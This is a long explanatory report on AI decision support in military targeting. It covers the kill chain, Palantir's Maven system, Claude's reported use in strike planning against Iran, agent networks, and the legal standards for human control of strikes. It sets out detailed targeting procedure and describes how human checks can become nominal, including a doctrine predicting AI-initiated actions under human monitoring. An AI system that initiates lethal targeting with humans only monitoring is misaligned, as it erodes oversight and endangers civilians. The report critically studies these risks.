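# Human control over military strikes planned by AI and approved by people

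## The steps from an objective to a strike, and the model's part in them

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, matching a weapon or some other means to it, and checking the result. Since late 2024 the United States has used a large language model (an AI model, trained on text, that answers, summarises and plans in ordinary language) inside the software its military staff use to find targets and plan strikes. A person still makes the release decision, which is the final human order to use a weapon against a particular target. The Pentagon points to that person when it explains how humans stay in control.

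How much control that gives the person depends on what they can know and do at that moment. Scholars and diplomats use the term "meaningful human control", which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be held responsible for it. Judging a strike by that standard requires knowing what happens before the order, and who or what does it.

### The kill chain

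Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual for targeting across the services, specifies what each step produces.

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Staff then decide whether it needs action now, can wait for the slower process, or is not a target, or whether it is too early to tell. Fixing means positively identifying it, locating it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimating how long it will stay within reach. Tracking means keeping sensors on it. If the sensors lose it, staff must usually fix it again and may have to go back to finding it.

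Most of the decisions are made in the step called "target". It begins with validation, the check that a nominated target is lawful, correctly identified and relevant to the objective. Staff then resolve any restrictions, compare weapons and units, and produce a collateral damage estimate, the forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects from a planned strike. Someone with the authority approves or refuses the strike. In the "engage" step, the order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it, while checks on the target's identity continue. Assessment begins by establishing whether the weapon hit and roughly what it did.

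These steps can overlap. A single aircraft that carries a camera and a bomb may perform nearly all of them, with a much shorter approval process.

American doctrine uses this fast form, "dynamic targeting", mostly for targets identified during the current day's operations. It uses "deliberate targeting" for targets that staff know about early enough to plan for. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating the two with moving and fixed targets, because planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets and may learn of a building too late to include it in the plan.

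### A planned target, from objective to assessment

Suppose an enemy army repairs its missile trucks in a walled depot on the edge of a town. The steps in this invented example follow the Joint Chiefs' six-phase targeting cycle.

The process starts before the depot has been chosen as a target. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, sets the objective of stopping the missile launches. The commander also sets priorities, lists the actions that forces may take, and names the people who may validate targets and approve target lists.

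In the second phase, intelligence analysts study the missile force as a system of launchers, fuel stores, resupply vehicles and command links. They judge that repair is a weak point, and one of them nominates the depot. (To nominate a person, object or place is to propose it as a target.) The analyst records the depot's function, its location and the points a weapon should hit in an electronic folder. A validation board then checks the folder against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when forces may shoot. If the depot passes, it joins a list of validated targets, sometimes with restrictions. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list.

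Analysts from the wider intelligence agencies may also check whether the depot matches its description in the folder, an optional step called vetting. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of being misdescribed or of having both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander can still strike if an agency has doubts.

The third phase matches weapons to the target. Specialists called weaponeers work out which munition would wreck the workshop, and trained staff estimate the harm around it. The commander may not decide on the casualty number alone, and if the expected harm passes a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A military lawyer advises on the law. In the account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, relayed in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*,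 the lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail before the planning staff turn the target database into a war plan.

Staff condense each target folder into a brief and rank the depot against everything else that components of the force want to hit. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the resulting list. Once the list is approved, planners in the component that will carry out the strike, such as the air component, assign forces and munitions to the depot. This produces a course of action, which is a proposal for which unit will strike, with what weapon, when and by what approach. Orders go out only after this step, and the units that receive them plan their missions in detail.

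On the day of the strike, the depot also goes through the kill chain, but faster, because for a planned target these steps mainly confirm earlier decisions. Sensors find and fix the depot again, staff check that it still matters and that nothing around it has changed, and an officer with authority delegated by the commander approves the release or calls off the strike. Afterwards, analysts assess the effects on the building, the repair work and the missile force as a whole, along with any civilian harm, and recommend whether to strike again.

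### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, recommendations or plans but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. The first difference they give is when each can be used. An autonomous weapon, such as an armed drone set to patrol the roads near the depot and hit anything that matches a missile truck, acts only while the mission is under way. Decision-support software can be used in almost any phase. It can propose the depot as a target, suggest the munition, follow the trucks and estimate the damage afterwards. Blanchard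 and Bruun think its use in the first phase, setting objectives, is still more hope than practice.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support software also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile truck attacks the bus unless something prevents it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person must believe it and act on it before the bus is attacked. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore limit their target types, area and running time, or give an operator a way to stop them. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue that safeguards should protect the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard what appears on the screen.

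That extra human step protects the people on the bus only if the user has some independent reason to doubt the software's output. Users are prone to both automation bias, accepting a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and algorithm aversion, rejecting the output even when it is the better guide. Software can influence the outcome even when it is correct, because a program that ranks targets determines which ones a busy staff looks at first.

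Writers on the subject often describe the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must act before the weapon fires, while a person on the loop can only intervene, and the system goes ahead if they do nothing. The American Patriot missile-defence system allows both arrangements. In manual mode the operator carries out the engagement, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the selected target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that the same equipment may count as decision support at one time and as an autonomous weapon at another, depending on its settings, its connections to weapons and its crew's orders.

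Both phrases usually describe only the moment of release, so they can miss earlier decisions. An officer may be in the loop when the bomb drops even though no human chose which forty of four thousand detections became target folders. Some contractors want people to step back further. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), for example, argues for planning software by the company Scale AI under a heading about going from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

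### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by the data-analysis company Palantir. It combines intelligence feeds and supports targeting and planning. The platform grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project founded in 2017 that initially used image recognition to sort drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform using official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by Katrina Manson. Much of this information comes from the people who build or buy the system, and demonstrations show software when it is working well.

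The system first collects data. Manson counted 179 sources in the version that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used in 2024. These include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target, and a person can confirm or correct the label. The boxes appear on a shared map beside the positions of friendly forces.

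From there the user can go straight to planning. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, an operator selects a detected target and sees a list of nearby aircraft or launchers, which can be compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm ranks them. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. The handovers were slow, but they also gave more people a chance to look at the target, and removing them is a loss if nobody replaces those checks. CSIS holds that the platform speeds up decisions without reducing rigour, but its account gives evidence on speed and staff size, not on the rate of wrong identifications.

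All of that can run without a language model. A Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform adds the language model. Its tools include one that analyses documents users upload, one that provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information and software, and one that lets staff build functions on a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. He said the models can also take in thousands of image detections and look for patterns over time.

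The depot example shows why this makes checking harder. The image model puts a box around a truck in the yard, and an analyst can compare the box with the picture in a second or two. A language model can read three months of boxes together with intercepted messages and old reports, and write that the yard is a repair depot for missile launchers and has been getting busier. That sentence is far more useful to a planner, but the evidence for it is spread across hundreds of items, and an analyst has to know which of them the model relied on to check it.

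### Claude in the war on Iran

Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's models powered the platform's language functions from then on. Claude's role after the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 is much less clear.

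Officials have confirmed a good deal about Maven but little about Claude. Klare (2026) collects their statements in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley said that Maven combined the intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. Neither man names Claude in the remarks Klare quotes.

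The stronger claims come from the press. According to the Washington Post, as summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Guardian added that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stocks and past results, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* repeats the Post's account, so it does not independently confirm it. In these reports, "the system" means Maven and Claude together, so it is unclear which of them did what.

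Defense One disputes the popular reading. It describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other modules work together and simplifies the operator's task, but does not itself recommend targets. The article's reasons include that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model, and that Palantir's platform already offered other AI models before Claude reached the classified networks. These are good reasons to think that Maven could run without Claude, but they are weaker evidence of what Claude did once it was there, and the article relies on Joshi for that.

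The two accounts may be closer than they look. Suppose an officer asks in plain English for the missile-repair sites that matter most this week. The model turns the question into searches, gathers what the other modules return and lists ten sites in order. Someone could fairly call that an interface, but the model's search terms and its interpretation of "matter most" would have helped decide whether a given depot came third or was left off the list.

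All these accounts lack the information that would settle the matter: what staff asked Claude, what it answered, what share of the struck targets had passed through it, and how often a person overruled it. Klare also says it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

### Successor models and the Agent Network

Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced a government ban on Anthropic's products after a dispute over the terms of their use. It gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, which put the deadline in late August 2026. Which model took over in Maven is not publicly established. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that Anthropic was not among them. Klare writes that OpenAI is one of the companies recruited to fill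 Anthropic's role. CSIS lists SpaceX, OpenAI and Google as having agreed to put their technology on classified networks, but found it unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven. Even with such an agreement, a model must still be integrated into the targeting software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that integration takes a lot of work and that the department would never again depend on a single model.

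The Pentagon has moved on to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own queries and tools. On 25 June 2026 it launched a project called Agent Network. According to the Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders clear options "within seconds", but the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, are contractors. The release doesn't name a language model.

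Other descriptions are less precise. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises the January strategy behind the project as running from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that work will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and describes humans in supervisory roles. That could mean that people must approve each step (in the loop) or that they watch and can object (on the loop).

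Even if a human approves every strike, agents change who makes the earlier decision about what to investigate. In Maven, as CSIS describes it, an analyst queries the language model. An agent that scans continuously selects what to investigate before an analyst is involved, and the commander may first see a depot as one of three finished options.

Opinions differ on whether agents can do this work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues on mathematical grounds that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each fragment of text it produces, and will invent an answer if a task needs more. This argument applies most strongly to a model working alone; an agent that hands the fuel calculation to an ordinary program avoids the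 limit for that calculation. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and worries more about a confident agent that nobody supervises and that keeps no log. A defence intelligence official outside the programme says that many offices are building their own agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

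### What reaches the person who decides

The officer who releases the weapon sees neither the folder nor the raw intelligence behind it. A teaching slide in Van Hoofstat (2018), in *Targeting*, gives an idea of what the officer does see. The target is a headquarters in an exercise set around Tripoli. The slide lists the bomb, the desired effect and the kinds of intelligence used, which are human sources and intercepted signals. The damage estimate appears to be 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and the attack is restricted to night. A careful reader could see that the restriction follows from the figures, but if the building had been wrongly identified as a headquarters, nothing on the slide would help the reader discover the mistake.

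Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* imagines the same difficulty under time pressure. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence that a man belongs to an enemy army. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the software's score, the system writes a report, and the command signs off quickly. The story correctly shows each person passing on a conclusion without the doubts about it, but it is fiction by an organisation critical of such systems and is not evidence of how often this happens.

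In a variation on the depot example, the army moved its repair work elsewhere last year and a bus company took over the yard. The image model correctly reports large vehicles. The language model, drawing on an old report, describes a repair depot for missile launchers. The weaponeer picks a bomb for a workshop, and the damage estimate assumes that workshops are empty at night, but the drivers sleep there between shifts. The brief holds four entries that agree, but three of them rest on the same old report. The officer looks at the live picture before giving the order and sees large vehicles in a walled yard, as the brief describes.

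## What law and policy ask of the person who approves a strike

If the officer gives the order and the bomb kills the sleeping drivers, their deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. An investigator would ask what the officer and the planners knew, what else they could have checked, and whether the harm they expected was excessive.

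Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain and Australia are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it. The United States disputes some of the treaty's details but accepts its main duties as customary law, which binds states because they have long followed it as law.

### The duties in an attack

The duty of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The depot met that definition last year but stopped meeting it when the army moved out, and no military gain can justify knowingly attacking a bus company's yard. If attackers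 doubt whether a place normally used by civilians has a military use, Article 52 of the Protocol requires them to presume that it has none. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, so a software confidence score of 94 per cent cannot determine whether the presumption applies.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. Attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Suppose the army had stayed in the depot and thirty civilians slept next door. A commander might accept two expected deaths to stop missile launches for a month, but not thirty. A collateral damage estimate quantifies the harm but not the advantage, and someone still has to weigh the two without a formula. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the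 International Review of the Red Cross, traces the habit of quantifying such decisions from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. It argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the judgement of context that a lawful proportionality decision needs.

Article 57 sets out the duties that put these principles into practice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The night-only restriction in the Tripoli exercise is one such precaution. If it becomes apparent before the weapon is beyond recall that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must stop the attack. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar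 advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

These tasks fall on planners as well as on the officer who gives the final order, which matters when software does part of the planning. For instance, the comparison of aircraft in the Maven demonstrations includes no measure of civilian harm, so a person, or another program whose output a person checks, has to account for it when choosing an aircraft.

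These duties extend only to what is feasible. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer with ninety seconds can check less than one with a day. But if headquarters set the ninety-second limit only to get through more targets, and nothing about the target required it, it is harder to argue that a longer check was not feasible.

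### The reasonable commander

Courts assess these decisions from the position of the person who made them. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. On proportionality, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander test. Officers can fail it by honestly believing a bad brief that a reasonable officer would have questioned, and they can pass it despite civilian deaths if they checked properly.

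Commanders have always relied on other people's work. A general who trusts a competent analyst's report usually acts reasonably without reading the intercepts behind it. One reason a well-tested model may deserve less trust is that the general can ask the analyst which report identified a depot and how old that report is. A language model can generate a fluent answer to the same question, but the answer may not describe how it reached its conclusion. Unless the software keeps links to the underlying records, the officer has only the model's output to rely on.

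It is also harder to say what information was "available". In the bus-yard case, the date of the old report was somewhere in the system, perhaps two clicks away, but the brief left it out. A prosecutor would say that a reasonable officer would have looked, and the defence would say that no officer with that screen and that queue of targets ever does. Both could be right about the facts, so the design of the software and the size of the queue matter legally as well as practically.

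Judges decide what is reasonable partly by looking at what competent commanders do, so if most officers come to accept AI recommendations within seconds, doing so may start to look reasonable. Article 57 offers some protection against this, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies in full even if others have stopped verifying.

Software can also add to what a reasonable commander must do. If a program could have compared the target folder with a public map and found a bus company at the address, that check was feasible, and an officer who had the program and ignored it would have to explain why.

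An officer's essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes how the test might feel in practice. At 2.47 in the morning, an Australian commander receives a recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94, based on sixteen hours of observation by people the commander has never met. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty of them. The commander improvises some questions, authorises the strike, and thinks about it for six months. The strike in this account goes well, which the writer attributes partly to luck. A single essay doesn't establish how often commanders make such decisions this quickly, but it shows how little of their reasoning may be left for a court to examine.

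### The Red Cross position on decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict and works to protect victims of war, commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to write *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* about this kind of software. The ICRC published its own observations at the front.

The ICRC accepts that commanders may use computer analysis and that they have to consider information from all available sources. In a submission to the United Nations, it says that well-designed and well-used decision support may help reduce civilian harm. But the ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations, such as whether an object is a lawful target or whether the expected harm is excessive. In its view, a commander who bases such a determination solely on one system's output is unlikely to have met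 the legal obligation.

The ICRC's standard may be harder to meet than it sounds. Few briefs rest on a single output, but software can merge several analyses that people used to carry out separately. Holland Michel warns that this may leave the human with nothing to do but approve or reject a finished plan, based on whether they trust the system. The number of entries in the bus-yard brief would suggest that the officer had met the standard, but tracing them to their origin would show that most came from one old report.

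The ICRC therefore wants measures that let users understand and challenge the output and leave them enough time to deliberate. It suggests designing systems so that staff can check a result against another source of information, and it wants users to be able to disregard the output in practice. It also cites US Army guidance that describes "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

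The first of these conditions may be very hard to meet. A traditional rule-based program gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can point to the rule it applied. A machine-learning system works from statistical patterns that nobody wrote down. Holland Michel finds that users face inherent obstacles in judging such a system's limits, and that these obstacles grow as its tasks become more complex and harder to measure. Deciding which repair site matters most in a given week is a very hard task to measure. If he is right, training users better will not be enough, and armed forces would have to keep the model's tasks narrow enough to check. The ICRC says only that caution is warranted, especially with tools that recommend actions or make predictions. Its reading of the law carries weight with military lawyers but does not bind states.

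### Whether Article 36 covers planning software

States have a separate duty to review new weapons long before any strike. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

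A language model that writes target briefs is much harder to classify as a weapon than a missile is. The case for reviewing it under Article 36 relies on the word "method". An army that begins to find and rank targets with a model has changed how it conducts attacks, and some of the resulting errors will be as lethal as those caused by a faulty guidance system. Among the scholars The Cove lists, Damian Copeland treats AI as a method of warfare and Klaudia Klonowska has written on Article 36 reviews of decision-support software.

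Maps, radios and spreadsheets also change how armies attack, but spreadsheets do not go through weapons review. Requiring review of every tool used in a targeting decision would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. A workable rule might depend on what the tool does. Unlike a program that only formats the brief, software that identifies a target, assesses its status or estimates the harm does work that Article 57 assigns to people, which is a reason to review it.

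A model would still be harder to review than a bomb. For a bomb, reviewers can examine test data on accuracy and blast. A model's lawfulness depends much more on the questions staff ask, the records it can read and the time staff have to check its answers, so a review of the model alone would miss most of what can go wrong. A supplier may also replace the model within months. Australia's March 2026 AI policy commits its armed forces to Article 36 reviews, and The Cove proposes requiring a fresh review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support tool. Its example is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. A review of Claude would reveal little about whatever model replaced it. Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders often can't tell whether one took place.

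### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement.

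The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, criticised the Pentagon for again leaving the term unexplained in its 2023 revision. American officials defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper, arguing that the right level of judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing incoming missiles can't deliberate the way staff planning next week's strikes can. But it also means nobody can say in advance what would breach the standard. Officials also read "judgment" more broadly than manual control, so that it can mean a person's earlier decision about when, where and why to use the weapon.

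For planning software the greater difficulty is the directive's scope. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems" and excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Three ways of attacking the depot show where the boundary falls:

- A model writes the target brief and proposes a course of action. An officer approves it and orders a crew to drop a bomb. The directive may cover the guided bomb, but not the model.
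- The planning program sends the target to an armed drone after an operator clicks "approve". The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, because it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers the drone, and arguably also the software that presents targets to its operator.
- The drone receives a description of missile trucks and an area to search, and attacks what it finds. It is an autonomous weapon and normally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials both before formal development and before fielding.

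On its natural reading, the directive does not cover a separate planning tool like the one in the first case, because its categories depend on what a weapon does once someone activates it. A lawyer could argue that the tool is part of the weapon system, which the Pentagon usually defines to include the related equipment and services that a weapon needs to work. But an aircraft can drop a bomb without a language model.

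Even in the second case, the standard is weak where it matters most for AI planning. An officer who clicks on the first of ten depots in a model's ranking has "selected" that target, which meets the definition even if the officer had no way to discover the bus company.

The directive requires weapons within its scope to have realistic testing against opponents who adapt, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and new tests if machine learning changes how they operate. Each requirement would also be useful for a program that writes target briefs, but the directive doesn't cover such programs. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap and calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions. An update that clarified only that term would still leave advisory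 software outside the directive.

The Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI do apply to such software, but they have less force. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which cover oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on how ten of more than 300 projects were applying them. The ten included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and ten is a small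 sample, so these answers do not give a failure rate for the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The office that teaches staff about them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### British, Australian and NATO formulations

A 2024 British defence ministry directive, JSP 936, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require appropriate levels of judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. The Cove, which compares these texts, describes them as closely related because they are all based on the same law of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

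The British and American wording is similar, but the British text covers more software. JSP 936 is a directive on AI across British defence, so it applies to a planning tool whether or not the tool counts as a weapon. But its term "oversight" could describe a person who watches a system work and intervenes only when something looks wrong. The American phrase "judgment over the use of force" suggests that someone thinks about the particular use of force, so where it applies, it arguably requires more of the person.

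Australia's 2026 policy also covers AI in general, and requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and controls in proportion to the risk. According to The Cove, no published Australian doctrine yet turns these requirements into a standard for an officer who receives an AI recommendation, and in practice Australians serving with allies follow whatever standard the ally built into the tool. In the 2.47 a.m. account, the commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. Australian law binds the commander in either case. The Cove suggests publishing a grid that sets out the required procedure for each stage of targeting, each tempo, and each role the AI plays.

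Forty-two states went further in a joint statement in September 2025 and backed "meaningful human control" as the standard for autonomous weapons. Australia did not join them. The Cove argues against Australia adopting the phrase, but treats it as a substantive proposal with consequences for procurement, training and the authorisation of strikes.

### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

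The Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the newest public edition is still the one from 2018. Bloomberg News journalists reviewed the new text, and their June report, which NDTV republished, is the source of what outsiders know about it.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI. It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it.

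The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use.

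The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and expectations about future wars. It described the additions on AI and on reducing civilian harm as key updates.

The reply does not contradict the chapter, since the reply concerns the present and the chapter the future. But the reply does not specify which decisions are "critical". The release decision presumably is, but the decision to open a folder on one yard and not another may not be. An agent that scans intelligence continuously can already initiate that earlier step while a human monitors. If that step is not "critical", the Pentagon's assurance could hold for every strike even if the practice in the new chapter had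 already begun at the earlier steps.

There is also a case for using AI as the doctrine proposes. In the new edition, AI is expected to compare data from several sources to test whether they agree, and targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check would have found the bus company, and it would support the duty to verify. How much the doctrine protects civilians will depend on whether staff have time to look at the flags. American joint doctrine guides commanders, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The doctrine cannot relax Article 57 for states bound by the treaty, or customary law for the United States.

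### The revised directive and the fiscal 2027 defence act

The ethical guidelines that the doctrine calls for might appear in a revised Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War ninety days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The stated purpose is to keep pace with AI and adopt it deliberately, in a way that respects the chain of command. This passage does not require the secretary to extend the directive to planning software. The deadline passed in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within thirty days of any change, so members of Congress may see a revision before the public does.

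Congress is also working on the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted in October that only the Senate text contained the section and that it might not survive into the final act. Secretary Pete Hegseth set a similar plan in motion on 30 September, with the aim of creating such a command by October 2027. Section 917 concerns who buys, tests and runs autonomous systems. The command's authority over testing could improve the evidence commanders receive about their tools, but the section would not specify what an officer should check before approving a target that software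 recommended.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

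Most countries at the conference supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the final text uses "develop" instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

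Even a strong treaty from this process would probably not cover Maven. The talks concern autonomous weapons, a category that excludes drones whose operators make all the targeting decisions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The ICRC's position paper (2026) describes autonomous weapons as dangerous because the user cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. An officer approving a planned strike on the depot knows the place and the time, but may not know whether the reasons for the strike are true. Rules on autonomous weapons would not address that problem. A state could accept a complete ban on these weapons and still approve target lists generated by a model.

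The ICRC law blog article *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) observes that armed forces now use AI decision support mainly before the use of force, in planning, targeting and assessing attacks. UN members have discussed these uses in separate talks on military AI. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that participants at a meeting in Geneva reached no consensus on options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

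Campaigners want governments to act before those talks produce anything. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls on states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI, including generative models, until safeguards exist. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36 (named after the treaty provision), Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI to generate, identify or recommend targets until new rules exist. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions.

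The phrase "primary basis" would be hard to apply to a brief that combines a model's summary, an image classifier's label and an analyst's confirmation. But it addresses the problem that the directive and the Geneva talks do not. To apply it, an investigator would have to trace the belief that the yard was a repair depot to its source and establish how much of it anyone had checked without the model.

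## Whether judgment at the last step is enough

Suppose the investigator finds that the belief came from a language model's summary. The officer read the brief carefully, was free to refuse, and approved the strike for sensible reasons. By the Pentagon's account, a person controlled that strike because a person made the release decision. Several philosophers and lawyers think that whether a person controlled it depends on how much was still undecided when the brief reached the officer.

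### The button and the light

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set out an early version of meaningful human control in response to British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 defence ministry doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 replied that someone always sets a few parameters for a machine, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

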